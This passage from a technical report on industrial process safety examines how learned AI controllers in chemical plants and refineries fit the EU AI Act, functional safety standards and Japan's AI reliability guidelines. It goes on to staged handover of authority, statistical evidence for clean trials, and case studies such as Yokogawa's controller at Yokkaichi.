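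Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, think the Act starts from the wrong idea of risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, they argue that risk in the Act means a threat to human and societal values, whereas in plant safety it means particular accidents, how uncertain they are and how much engineers know about them. They accept that the Act covers energy infrastructure, but think it may address only a narrow part of the risk there.

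They also object that approaches to AI risk generally test the model in isolation and rely too much on people as the last barrier, assuming that human oversight is always possible. The experiments on operators support this point.

Ringstad and colleagues instead propose including AI in the accident analyses that plants already make. These often use a bow-tie diagram, with the dangerous event in the middle, the barriers that prevent it on the left and the barriers that limit its consequences on the right. A model can itself be a barrier, if it shuts equipment down. It can also affect how well a technical barrier works, for example by monitoring the condition of a shut-off valve, or how well people perform a safety task, for example by diagnosing a fault during an alarm flood. Each of these three roles needs different evidence. The approach makes good sense for a plant, though Ringstad and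 colleagues say it still needs practical tools.

The European Union partly answers this in the preamble to the amending law, which says that the Act's requirements deal with dangers specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and are meant to complement existing product safety law. Companies may assess those dangers as part of their current risk management. The European Commission adds that the infrastructure category exists because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale, so the Act addresses physical harm as well as rights.

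The criticism is therefore too broad, but it is partly right. The Act's classes do not depend on how often an accident would happen. If a model's errors make unprotected overheating ten times as frequent, the increase appears in the plant's own analysis, but the model's legal class may stay the same. The reply also concerns product safety law, so it has little bearing on a water or gas network under the infrastructure route.

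### Why learned models fit the functional safety standards poorly

To limit how often accidents happen, plants use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to the process industries. Under IEC 61511, a plant identifies its hazards, decides how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and specifies what that function must do. Engineers then build the function, test it against the specification and have independent people assess it. Once it is in service, they test it regularly and review every modification.

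The vessel's trip suits this process well because it has a simple specification, which is to stop the feed when the temperature reaches 12 K above normal. An engineer can find the line of logic that does this and test it just below and just above the limit. A neural network trained to recognise dangerous conditions has training data instead of such a specification, and its behaviour comes from thousands of fitted numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Reviewers can follow the rules for checking code and still not know how the network will respond to unfamiliar plant conditions.

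The failure-rate calculations used for valves do not apply to software either, because software does not wear out. The standards control software faults mainly through careful specification, coding and review, but a learned model is developed largely without these steps.

Testing seems to offer a way round this. If a function passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure is below p when

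(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 ÷ p.

SIL 1 requires a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 tests without a failure. SIL 2 takes 299 and SIL 3 takes 2,995. A simulator could run that many in an afternoon, but the result holds only if the tests resemble real emergencies and include them in the right proportions, even those nobody has foreseen. A vessel whose trip acts once in ten years provides almost no real cases for comparison. If the plant has an unrecorded bypass, the tests don't represent its actual condition. If the model is retrained, all the tests must be repeated.

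By the same reasoning, a model in continuous control would need to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to support HSE's limit of one such failure per 100,000 hours. It is therefore hard to show from experience alone that a learned model meets even this modest limit, which a plant may assume for ordinary control.

IEC 61508 also lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" in software at SIL 2 and above. The entry predates today's learned models, and designers may still use the technique if they can justify it well. Few would try to do so where a simple temperature limit is enough.

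These standards draw a different boundary from the AI Act's, separating the safety system from everything else. A learned model that is only part of ordinary control can therefore run in closed loop without a safety integrity level (SIL). The standards also allow machines to act without people, as happens in a trip.

### Standards written for AI

CISA and its partners observe that most international AI standards suit office computing better than plants. Two documents from 2024 are more relevant to plants. One, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI and functional safety. It is a technical report, so it offers analysis and methods but sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function, and that classification is applied here to the vessel.

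| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the running safety function | A model decides when to trip |
| B | Used only to develop the safety function | An AI tool helps engineers write the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A model sets the water flow, and its errors make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside it and unable to affect it | A model forecasts orders for office supplies |

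Level C is the most useful idea here, because many owners would say an optimising model has nothing to do with safety. The report also groups AI by how far existing methods can establish that it is safe: the ordinary standards are enough for some AI, engineers can add further methods for other kinds, and no adequate set of methods exists yet for the rest. The safeguards it discusses include a supervising function that keeps the AI within fixed limits, much like the runtime monitor on the vessel.

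ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take control of an AI system. It treats a handover as a process with its own duration, cost and uncertainty, and it also covers whether whoever takes over can observe the system's state. A designer who followed it would have to provide a button for taking over and also consider what happens to the vessel while control passes from the model to the operator. The specification sets no limit on how long the transfer may take.

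ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to the report on functional safety, is meant to supply what the report lacks, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Its committee was still drafting it in 2025. TS 8200 is due for its regular review in 2027. Until the TS 22440 requirements are in use, plant operators who want to use a learned model in a safety function have to negotiate with their assessor, case by case, what evidence is needed.

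### The position of nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have mostly relied on their existing rules. In September 2024 the regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which creates no new legal duties. It starts from established safety and security engineering and adds advice on human factors, system architecture and managing an AI system throughout its life.

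The NRC's 2023 strategy for AI describes four levels of autonomy. AI gives people insights at the lowest level, works with them on a decision at the second, decides under human supervision at the third, and decides alone at the highest. The levels help the agency prepare for applications but do not permit any of them.

Older rules are more specific about who may act. US law has long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly change a reactor's power. The NRC has been revising its regulations since 2025, so an applicant would need to check the current text. In Britain, under ONR's 30-minute rule, fixed, testable systems handle fast faults. Both rules leave little room for learned models in direct reactor control, although regulators did not write them with such models in mind. Learned models would be easier to introduce first in maintenance, inspection and advice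 to operators.

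## Japan's procedure for setting the reliability a plant model needs

Japanese authorities have published a procedure for working out how carefully to build a particular model, a question on which European law and the functional safety standards give owners little help. The procedure is in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which come from the ministries for industry and labour and the national fire agency. The guidelines cover refineries and chemical works, which the European Union's infrastructure route leaves out. The 2021 text is the second edition, and there seems to be no third.

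The guidelines are not binding. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's covering notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), went to prefectures and fire departments as advice. But the guidelines have some indirect legal weight, because a 2020 notice under Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act lets plants use AI in certain inspections if they take safety into account with the help of documents such as the guidelines.

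One plant owner told the ministries that the company would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, because nobody had properly assessed the AI's reliability, and added that such equipment might not need maintenance at all. Owners also tend to demand 100% accuracy, which a model fitted to data can't reach. The ministries' approach is to reduce the plant's dependence on the model through interlocks, limits and people, and then set the required reliability to match the remaining dependence.

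### Three layers of quality

The procedure starts from what the plant needs and works down to how engineers build the model. "Quality in use" is what the whole system must achieve for its users, such as keeping the cooled vessel's temperature within its limits without wasting pump energy. "External quality" is what the learned part must achieve to make that possible, such as never proposing a flow below a safe minimum. "Internal quality" covers how engineers collect the data and train, test and maintain the model.

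Each requirement in the first two layers concerns either risk avoidance or performance, which have separate scales. The scale for risk avoidance, called AISL (AI safety level), has the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. There are three values for models that need no SIL (0, 0.1 and 0.2) because machine learning has no established equivalent of the ordinary quality control that conventional software gets when it needs no SIL. The ministries took this division from the first edition of the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2021), which the Japanese research institute AIST wrote for all industries.

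The performance scale, AIPL (AI performance level), runs from 0 to 2. Level 0 is for trials that are still looking for a suitable measure of performance, level 1 for targets the developers try to meet, and level 2 for targets that are mandatory or very demanding. The two results together determine how strictly engineers must build the model:

| Internal quality level | Required by AISL | Required by AIPL |
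|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

The stricter result applies, so a model with no safety role but a binding energy target still has to meet level 2. Each level requires different evidence. At level 1, engineers show that a model stays stable when its inputs vary slightly by recording the methods they used to prevent overfitting. At level 2, they also test the model on data with a little noise added. For the vessel, they might shift the temperature readings by 0.1 K and check that the proposed flow hardly changes. At level 3, they need a formal guarantee of this stability.

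### The procedure step by step

The level for risk avoidance comes from five steps:

1. Engineers decide whether the safety system as a whole needs a new SIL assessment. It usually does if the equipment falls under the functional safety standards. They can skip the assessment if an accepted method such as a HAZOP has already confirmed the plant's safety, or if independent safety systems of proven reliability prevent a wrong output from doing harm. If they need the assessment, they go to step 4.
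2. Otherwise, they look up the level in the table below. An asterisk means that too much may depend on the model for a quick estimate. They then go to step 4, or change the design and start again.
3. If the system has an external safety mechanism, they lower the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The quick route ends here.
4. In the SIL assessment, they work out how much of the required reliability falls to the model. If the model would need SIL 2 or higher, they must redesign the system and return to step 1.
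5. They convert the result. SIL 1 becomes AISL 1. If the model needs no SIL, they use the figure in the table, or 0.2 where the table has an asterisk.

An external safety mechanism is conventional software or hardware that limits or overrides the model's output, such as the fixed software that enforces the vessel's operating envelope. It must run constantly, and engineers must design it based on a SIL assessment. The vessel's trip works regardless of what the model does, so it doesn't count in step 3, but it can reduce the severity that engineers look up in step 2.

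| Worst result of a wrong output | Output goes straight to the plant | A person checks the model's judgement | A person decides, using the output as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: death, disabling injury or many serious injuries, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | * | * | * |
| II: injuries that need medical attention, or direct damage of at least 10 million yen | * | * | 0.2 |
| III: scratches at most, or direct damage below 10 million yen | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
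| III′: as III, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV: no injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers use the worse of the injury and the damage. They don't consider how often the event would happen, because the table assumes a high frequency throughout. Only the SIL assessment takes frequency into account.

A flow diagram in the guidelines defines the three columns by who makes the final decision. In the first column, the software's decision is final. In the second, the software produces a judgement, but a person always checks it before anything happens. In the third, the software supplies information and the person makes the judgement. An operator on the loop doesn't check every output, so that arrangement belongs in the first column.

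For the vessel, the required level depends mostly on the trip. Without it, too little water could cause a runaway reaction and kill someone, which puts the vessel in row I, where every column has an asterisk and no amount of human review helps. With a trip of proven reliability, the worst outcome is a shutdown that injures nobody and causes hardly any direct damage. This puts the vessel in row IV, where the level is 0 even in closed loop.

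Owners may usually leave out lost production, which counts as indirect damage, but they are expected to include it if they bought the model partly to prevent such losses. A minor loss of profit would put the vessel in row III, where it matters again whether a person reviews the flow.

### AISL 1 does not mean SIL 1

The names SIL and AISL are similar enough to cause a dangerous mistake. If a SIL assessment assigns SIL 1 to the model, engineers must build it to AISL 1. But the Liaison Council of Three Ministries states that satisfying AISL 1 is not enough for a model to be used as SIL 1. The model must also conform to IEC 61508.

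AISL 1 requires the strictest of the three ways of building a model but, unlike SIL 1, does not specify a failure rate. The ministries offer SIL 1's range of failure probabilities as a possible reference and let the owner and supplier set numerical targets. Developers either meet each requirement or explain why it does not apply. They could therefore complete the documentation for a carefully built model that still fails too often in emergencies.

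The ministries ruled out SIL 2 and above for learned models because of the state of international discussion in March 2021, and they planned to review the limit. They also give no credit for running several models side by side, so an ensemble of ten networks counts as one model. This is sensible because models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

### Two of the guidelines' own cases

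The first case is a model that detects early signs of abnormality, from 20 or 30 minutes to a few days ahead. Faults are rare in plant data, so the model learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alert when readings depart from it. For safety, it must miss as few abnormalities as possible, identify their location and severity correctly, and raise the alert in time for people to act. For performance, it must raise few enough false alarms that checking them doesn't take too much of the operators' time.

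An operator checks each alert against the ordinary readings before acting, which puts the system in the second column. Independent interlocks protect the plant, but no external safety mechanism corrects the model. The guidelines leave the owner to judge the severity. If a missed warning could cause 5 million yen of damage to a pump but no injuries, the severity falls in row III, so the level is 0.2 and the model needs internal quality level 2.

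The guidelines' opening summary gives a tentative level of 0.1 for an example system of the same kind. Owners should not copy that figure, because the table never gives 0.1 in the second column without an external safety mechanism.

The second case is optimisation. One refinery switched between types of crude oil roughly every three days. Each switch took an experienced operator about half a day and meant adjusting more than ten settings at once. A reinforcement-learning model trained on a simulator can propose the settings instead. In the guidelines' version of this case, the operator decides whether to use them, a separate monitor checks whether the equipment is nearing a dangerous condition, and an emergency shutdown works independently. The third column therefore applies. The model receives no SIL in a SIL assessment, and the final level is between 0 and 0.2, depending on severity.

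Suppose a bad setting could cause 20 million yen of damage, which falls in row II. The table shows the lookup result for both systems if the person's role changes.

| Who acts on the output | Early warning, 5 million yen | Optimisation, 20 million yen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since it goes straight to the plant | SIL assessment or redesign | SIL assessment or redesign |
| A person checks the model's judgement | 0.2 (the guidelines' case) | SIL assessment or redesign |
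| A person decides, using it as information | 0.1 | 0.2 (the guidelines' case) |

If the operator is removed from the optimisation case, the final level depends on a new SIL assessment. If the assessors still assign no SIL to the model, step 5 gives 0.2, as before. But they can no longer count on the operator to reject a bad setting, so they may well assign SIL 1, which means internal quality level 3. If they assign SIL 2, the engineers must redesign the system.

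The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes two systems that companies have used to optimise plant settings. With the system from Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, an operator judged whether each proposed setting was appropriate. The system from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks sent its settings straight to the plant. Its model also had to indicate when conditions lay outside its training data, and the developers had to limit how often it wrongly treated unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

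JSR's elastomers business later became ENEOS Materials, which adopted Yokogawa's controller after a year of tests. According to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI*, the controller now runs a distillation column directly. The ministries had advised developers to plan for such a change while people still check the model's output, by considering how the required reliability level would rise if those checks stopped.

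### What the credit for a person assumes

In row III, letting a person decide instead of just checking the model's judgement lowers the required level from 0.2 to 0.1. Adding an external safety mechanism has the same effect. Engineers must base the design of that mechanism on a SIL assessment, but the procedure requires no evidence about the person. The guidelines exclude staff procedures and manuals, as well as user interface design.

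The weakest part of the method is how it credits human operators. Process engineers give credit for an operator's response only if the operator has an alarm, training and enough time. The Japanese table would give the same credit even if the operator had only 90 seconds to respond or read the same faulty meter as the model. The early-warning case does require timely alerts, but the owner has to define "timely".

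The boundary between the second and third columns is also questionable. An alert that something is abnormal counts as a judgement, while a complete set of recommended settings counts as information and gets the lower level. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found more harm once automation chose an action, which suggests the opposite order. If an operator accepts every recommended setting, the model's use in effect belongs in the first column.

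A model can also be wrong without giving anyone an output to check. The guidelines handle this well in a case about photographs of pipes. No engineer looks at a pipe that the model judges to need no inspection, so the first column applies. In a similar system from Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC, patrols continued alongside the model. The developers noted that the classification would change if engineers stopped checking the pipes that the model rated as sound.

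The early-warning system has the same weakness, because it gives no alert when it misses an abnormality. It belongs in the second column only while operators keep reading the instruments themselves, as they did before the plant had the model. If the alerts prove reliable, operators will probably read the instruments less, and the system will come to belong in the first column even though its code hasn't changed.

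### How much use the procedure has had

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries published seven company examples, covering pipe thickness, corrosion, catalyst wear, early warnings and optimisation. They show that companies can apply the procedure to real systems. The summary does not give the safety level that each system reached, or any data on whether models built to a higher safety level make fewer dangerous errors. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* reports wider adoption since the first edition of November 2020, but gives no figures.

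Other organisations have built on the procedure. NITE (2022), a public evaluation institute, proposed using it for AI technologies that nobody had yet tested with field data. Applicants would check themselves against the guidelines' record form, which is a modest standard of proof. 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues adapted the guidelines to nuclear power and worked on a different quick method for setting the level of risk avoidance, as described in *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*. Eto, Onodera and colleagues presented the second edition of that adaptation in *Development of Basic Concept of AI/ML Quality Management*.

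The plant guidelines still take their quality layers and requirements from the first edition of the AIST guideline. AIST has since produced a third edition, published in English as the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023).

The procedure also has a gap in that engineers assess each model separately, even when the output of one becomes the input of another. If a soft sensor feeds an optimiser, both could pass even though an error in the soft sensor would cause errors in the optimiser.

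### Changes to the plant after start-up

One part of internal quality concerns keeping the model good enough once it is in service, and the ministries stress its importance because maintenance and product changes alter a plant over time. Their checklist for developers includes these points:

- Replacing, adjusting or modifying parts may change the data.
- A major repair calls for a new accuracy check and tuning of the model.
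- Removing or altering neighbouring equipment can matter too, because it changes how much sun and wind reach the equipment that the model monitors.
- Developers should record the model's assumptions and training data before start-up, so that staff can consult them whenever something changes.

The advice is to update an optimising model whenever equipment or operating procedures change. That is right when the change is deliberate and sound, but a fault or a forgotten bypass needs fixing first.

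Most of these checks also depend on someone knowing that a change has occurred. Opening the vessel's bypass would not have prompted any of them, because the technician who opened it was only servicing a meter. Two other items, regular accuracy checks on operating data and comparison with conventional methods, give some protection. For the vessel, the conventional method would be the heat balance. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries requires owners to manage changes that result from introducing a model, but lets them choose how.

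Changes can make the required reliability level wrong, as well as the model. The result for the vessel depends on a working trip. If technicians bypass the trip for a test, the worst consequence of a wrong flow goes from row IV back to row I. Quality staff would not catch this change during operation, because they check the model against the level that engineers set before development. The owner needs to repeat the procedure from step 1 whenever a safeguard or the operator's role changes, and should stop using the model for control while the trip is off.

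## Planning the boundary and moving it in stages

The Japanese procedure sets how carefully engineers must build a model. The crew also need to know what the model may do during their shift, who can overrule it and what takes over the valve if it stops. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify any of this. *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, an article in the trade magazine Manufacturing Today, gives the example of an AI system that works through the night and leaves a long queue of recommendations to be approved in the morning. People are formally in control, but nobody has decided which recommendations need their judgement or how soon.

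### The written boundary

A plant can record the boundary in a short document with one entry for each decision. Each entry states the model's authority, its operating envelope, the triggers that hand control to a person, the person responsible, the fallback and the conditions for suspending the model. A trigger removes the model's control temporarily, while a suspension lasts until someone has checked the plant or the model and approved the model's return to service. The table shows three entries for the cooled vessel, with its bypass closed as intended.

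| | Trim the water flow | Change the production rate | Restart after a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's authority | Sets the flow itself | Proposes a change; the operator approves each one | Advises only |
| Operating envelope | Steady running, within 2 kg/s of the flow the reaction needs | Steady running, 90% to 110% of normal, in steps of at most 5% | May list start-up conditions not yet met; sends no commands |
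| Handover triggers | Vessel 2.5 K above normal, thermometers disagree, or heat balance off by more than 3.1 kg/s | The same, or spare cooling below 100 kW | Every restart |
| Responsible person | Shift operator | Shift operator | Shift supervisor |
| Fallback | PID temperature loop | Hold the present rate; the operator may lower it | Feed stays off, cooling continues |
| Suspend the model if | Someone opens the bypass, works on a sensor or disables the trip | The same, or the raw material changes | Nobody has checked the readings since the trip |

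Operators change every shift, so each entry also needs one named engineer who keeps it up to date. Manufacturing Today's article likewise recommends a named owner for each type of decision, even where the system does most of the routine work.

Raising production by 5% adds 50 kW of heat and requires another 1.2 kg of water per second. If the water flow did not increase, the vessel would reach its trip point in 100 minutes, or in about 21 if the reaction speeds up as it warms. The operator can therefore take a few minutes to consider the request, and the plant loses only some production if the operator refuses it.

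The entries affect one another. At normal production, the model may lower the flow to 21.9 kg per second. At 105% of normal production, the reaction needs 25.1 kg per second, so the minimum has to rise to 23.1. If the software kept the old minimum, the model could leave the vessel 135 kW short of cooling, and the trip would be 37 minutes away instead of 60. The software should therefore raise the flow limits before it carries out an approved increase in production.

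Restarting stays with people because someone has to find out what caused the trip, and because start-ups are hazardous with or without a learned model. An explosion at Ras Laffan in Qatar in June 2026 happened during a gas plant's start-up, according to The National's *Qatar gas plant blast leaves 54 injured and 18 missing* (2026). Later that day, *At least 13 killed and 66 injured in explosion* (Mostafa, 2026) reported the higher toll and said the authorities had called it an "operational accident". Start-ups also keep operators busy. Colin Hams of the automation company Honeywell says manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds when a plant leaves steady running, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026).

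### Five stages of authority

A new model should not begin with the authority in the table. It can earn it in stages, separately for each decision.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence for the next step | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Software logs the model's proposals; the crew do not see them | Proposals stay within limits in live running and in replays of past upsets; the heat balance adds up | Missing or wrong input data |
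| Advice | Operators see each proposal and enter it by hand if they agree | Accepted settings have the predicted effect; engineers can explain the rejections | A dangerous proposal, or more rejections than before |
| Action after approval | Software carries out what the operator approves | The valve receives exactly the approved setting; operators catch wrong proposals in a simulator | Operators approve without checking |
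| Supervised closed loop | The model acts while an operator watches | Enough clean trials; every handover and fallback test works | A harmful error, a failed handover or an unexplained gap in the heat balance |
| Wider authority | Wider limits, more equipment or less watching | New evidence for each extension | The same, or conditions that the evidence does not cover |

During the unseen stage the plant follows its existing controller, so engineers can't observe the effect of the model's settings. If the model proposes 22.5 kg of water per second while the PID loop holds 23.9, the temperature stays steady and the proposal looks harmless. Engineers have to calculate that 1.4 kg per second less water would leave 59 kW of heat in the vessel and warm it by 0.14 K a minute.

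In the advisory stage, the model's settings get a real test only when operators accept them. Each rejection needs a reason in the log, because it can mean either that the model is wrong or that the operator knows about a change the model's data do not show. Engineers also need to ask whether operators make other adjustments to compensate for the settings they accept, since those adjustments would stop in closed loop.

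Approving every adjustment is more practical when decisions are infrequent. Production changes might come up a few times a week and can stay at this stage permanently. The flow model proposes an adjustment every five minutes, or 288 a day, too many for anyone to examine carefully. The plant could limit the flow model's approval stage to a few day shifts with an extra operator, just long enough to test the connection between the model and the valve.

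Guerin and colleagues make measurement a condition of deploying agents in a mine's control centre, and they want delays reported as a median and a high percentile against a stated limit. In the same way, plants could measure how long their operators take to answer requests for approval. If half the answers come within two minutes but one in 20 takes more than 15, requiring approval is a poor arrangement for any decision that must be made within 15 minutes.

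The last stage combines three kinds of extension, and a plant should make them one at a time so that it can tell which one caused any trouble. At the Fadhili gas plant, the three phases extended the learned controllers' authority section by section, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Good performance on one decision is weak evidence of good performance on another, so a year of trimming the vessel's flow well does not show that a model can choose a production rate.

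A person should sign off on each step forward. Steps back should happen automatically when a listed condition occurs, even if no one has shown that the model was at fault. How long the model stays at the earlier stage depends on the cause. After a sensor repair, it can return to closed loop once the checks pass. A retrained model is a different program, so it has to run unseen again, though perhaps for less time.

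### How many clean decisions are enough

Engineers can also use the formula for testing safety functions to decide how many clean trials are enough. If they have seen no harmful error in n independent trials, they can use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one error in those trials would have been more than 95%.

A run of 300 decisions without a harmful error shows only that the rate of harmful errors is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such decisions. If one harmful error occurs in n decisions, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 decisions.

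Engineers have to define a harmful error before they start counting errors. For the vessel, it could be any setting that would have taken the temperature past the alarm threshold if nobody had intervened. The count must include settings that an operator or a fixed limit blocked. Otherwise the record measures the combined performance of the model, the operator and the limits, and it no longer applies once the operator stops checking the settings.

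At 288 decisions a day, the vessel's model would make 30,000 in 104 days, but decisions made five minutes apart are hardly independent. If conditions stay much the same through an eight-hour shift, a model that gets the first decision right will probably get the other 95 right too, so it is safer to treat the whole shift as one trial. The 104 days contain 312 shifts. If none of them contains a harmful error, that shows only that fewer than about 1% of shifts do, which could still mean ten such shifts a year.

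Routine operation also provides little evidence of how the model handles upsets. If upsets take up 2% of running time, only 600 of the 30,000 decisions are made during them. Those 600 may come from just ten separate events, and a model that fails in a quarter of all upsets still has about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a failure. Replaying past upsets in a simulator adds trials, but only for faults someone thought to include. The entry for the flow therefore restricts the model to steady running, however good its overall record.

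A change to the plant weakens the earlier evidence because the trials took place on different equipment. Even 30,000 clean decisions by the vessel's model with the bypass open would have given no assurance about its decisions after someone closed the bypass, when the model's settings became 6 kg per second too low. If something the model depends on changes, engineers should restart the count for the affected decisions, unless tests show that the plant still responds as before. Routine replacements, such as a new gasket, don't usually justify a restart.

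This limits how much evidence a plant can collect. If something relevant changes every four months, the longest clean run is about 365 shifts, and the bound never falls below about 0.8% of shifts, however long the plant runs. An operating record can justify letting a model save energy, but it cannot replace the trip.

### Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi

The fullest account of these stages in a chemical plant comes from the companies that carried them out. Yokogawa and JSR, the plant's owner at the time, let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The column, at Yokkaichi in Japan, purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS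 put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support, says the owner chose this task because conventional control had not solved it, and did not change control loops that already worked.

The team first trained the controller on a simulator. Engineers then checked it against past and live data, and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The controller operated the valves directly only after this, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control.

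The companies reported that during the 35 days operators only had to monitor the column, nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. If the controller acted every 15 minutes, as operators had done, it made 3,360 decisions, and the bound is about 1 harmful error in 1,100. If each day counts as one trial, the bound is about one day in 12. The run was a good reason to continue the test but weak evidence about rare errors.

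Plant staff also recall that operators called during the run to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* presents this as early nervousness that later faded. The calls also suggest that the operators were unsure of their authority. A written boundary should let them stop the AI first and call afterwards.

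The owner, now ENEOS Materials, says the controller has since run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa reports that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. In these accounts, neither company says how many recommendations operators rejected in the six months, how often anyone has stopped the controller since the first run, or how it behaved in serious upsets.

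The two accounts also differ on what happened after the maintenance shutdown in early 2022. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited the model's ability to stay in use after modifications to the plant as a sign of robustness. It later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both could be true if the announcement meant that the old model would still have worked. But if a new version took over, the 35 clean days were achieved by the earlier version.

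A related company, ENEOS (2024), has used AI control on a larger scale. Since January 2024, an AI system has continuously run a crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery. The system monitors 24 key quantities using up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once. It stays in control while the refinery switches between crude oils, which is much harder than steady operation. ENEOS reports better stability and efficiency than under manual operation, but its announcement includes no figures for either and does not describe the operator's role.

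### Honeywell at Borouge and Evonik Oxeno's advice system

Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Cognition, a set of AI functions for its control systems, on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement, it refers to a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge had already announced on 7 January that the trial was complete, following tests in 2025, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). The company saw potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs.

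These are estimates of what the technology might achieve, not savings that Borouge measured over a stated period. Neither announcement gives the length of the trial, the process unit, the number of interventions or what the operators did. Honeywell describes the operators' role only for the product in general. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026) reports that operators can pause it, review its planned actions, and allow or refuse them.

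Some functions can act in closed loop, for example by replacing the reading of a drifting sensor with a calculated value. Hams says that a plant's own experts verify each situation before the product handles it, and that plants can start with fixed rules and add learned models later. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the Borouge trial depended on learned models. The sensor function would need its own entry in a written boundary, because a healthy sensor can look faulty after someone has altered the plant. For example, if a technician opened the vessel's bypass, the software might wrongly identify the flow meter as faulty.

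Honeywell also reports that in several pilots the product made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. On the vessel, that would extend the operator's 15 minutes before the trip to 20 to 25, enough to reach the lower end of the EEMUA guide's range. But a plant has to plan for the shortest warnings, which can't be determined from an average.

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses its COMPAS system only to advise operators, who make the final decision. In November 2026 Evonik reported in its own magazine that the system was in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model of the process, which they had checked against plant data, and trained fast AI models on the results. Within seconds, a dashboard shows the recommended way to run the plant. According to Evonik, the first applications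 used about 6% less steam per unit of product and cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The team hopes for savings of 9% to 18% in the long term.

If these figures hold, a plant can get useful savings without giving the model control. Part of the saving comes from running closer to product quality limits than operators traditionally do. That is reasonable for quality, but running closer to the vessel's limits must not use up the spare cooling. Simulation also supplies examples of rare conditions that historical data lack, though it cannot include a bypass that the engineers don't know about.

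### Staffing, drills and review dates

Honeywell presents its product as a way for each operator to take on more and for less experienced people to run a plant. This will appeal to owners who are short of staff, but the same operators have to take over when the models give way. Owners should therefore treat a cut in crew size as an extension of the models' authority and require separate evidence for it.

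The crew has to be large enough for times when several models return control to operators at once. Suppose a power dip sends six models to their fallbacks, and each of the six processes they control needs five minutes of an operator's attention within the first 15 minutes. That is 30 minutes of work in 15 minutes, so the plant needs two operators, even if one is enough on most days. A second operator on call counts only if they can arrive and understand the situation in time.

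Simulator sessions let crews practise handling upsets, but they do not show whether the real fallback works. To test the fallback, the vessel's crew could switch the model off during steady running, perhaps once a month, and use the PID loop for an hour. They would check that the flow doesn't jump and the temperature stays steady, then control the valve by hand for a while. An experienced colleague should stand by, and the trip must be working.

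The 3/n rule applies to people as well. A plant that assumes its operators fail no more than one time in ten needs about 30 successful takeovers in a row to support that figure. Five crews that each have a simulator session every three months collect 20 takeovers a year, so reaching 30 takes 18 months. The result covers only the kinds of fault they practised. Unannounced exercises are better evidence, since people perform better when they know what is coming.

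If a crew fails a drill, the model should go back to only giving advice on that shift, even if its own record is perfect. It was allowed to change settings itself partly because the crew could take over, and entering the settings by hand gives the crew some of the practice they have lost.

Each entry in the boundary should have an expiry date, as a temporary change to the plant does. If nobody renews it, the model drops to advice. For the vessel, the engineer responsible might keep to this schedule:

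- Every week, look through the rejections, the handovers and the feedback loop's corrections.
- Every month, check the heat balance and the spare cooling.
- Every three months, review the drills and the count of clean shifts.
- Every year and after each overhaul, go through the whole entry, including the reliability level the model needs and whether the crew has changed.

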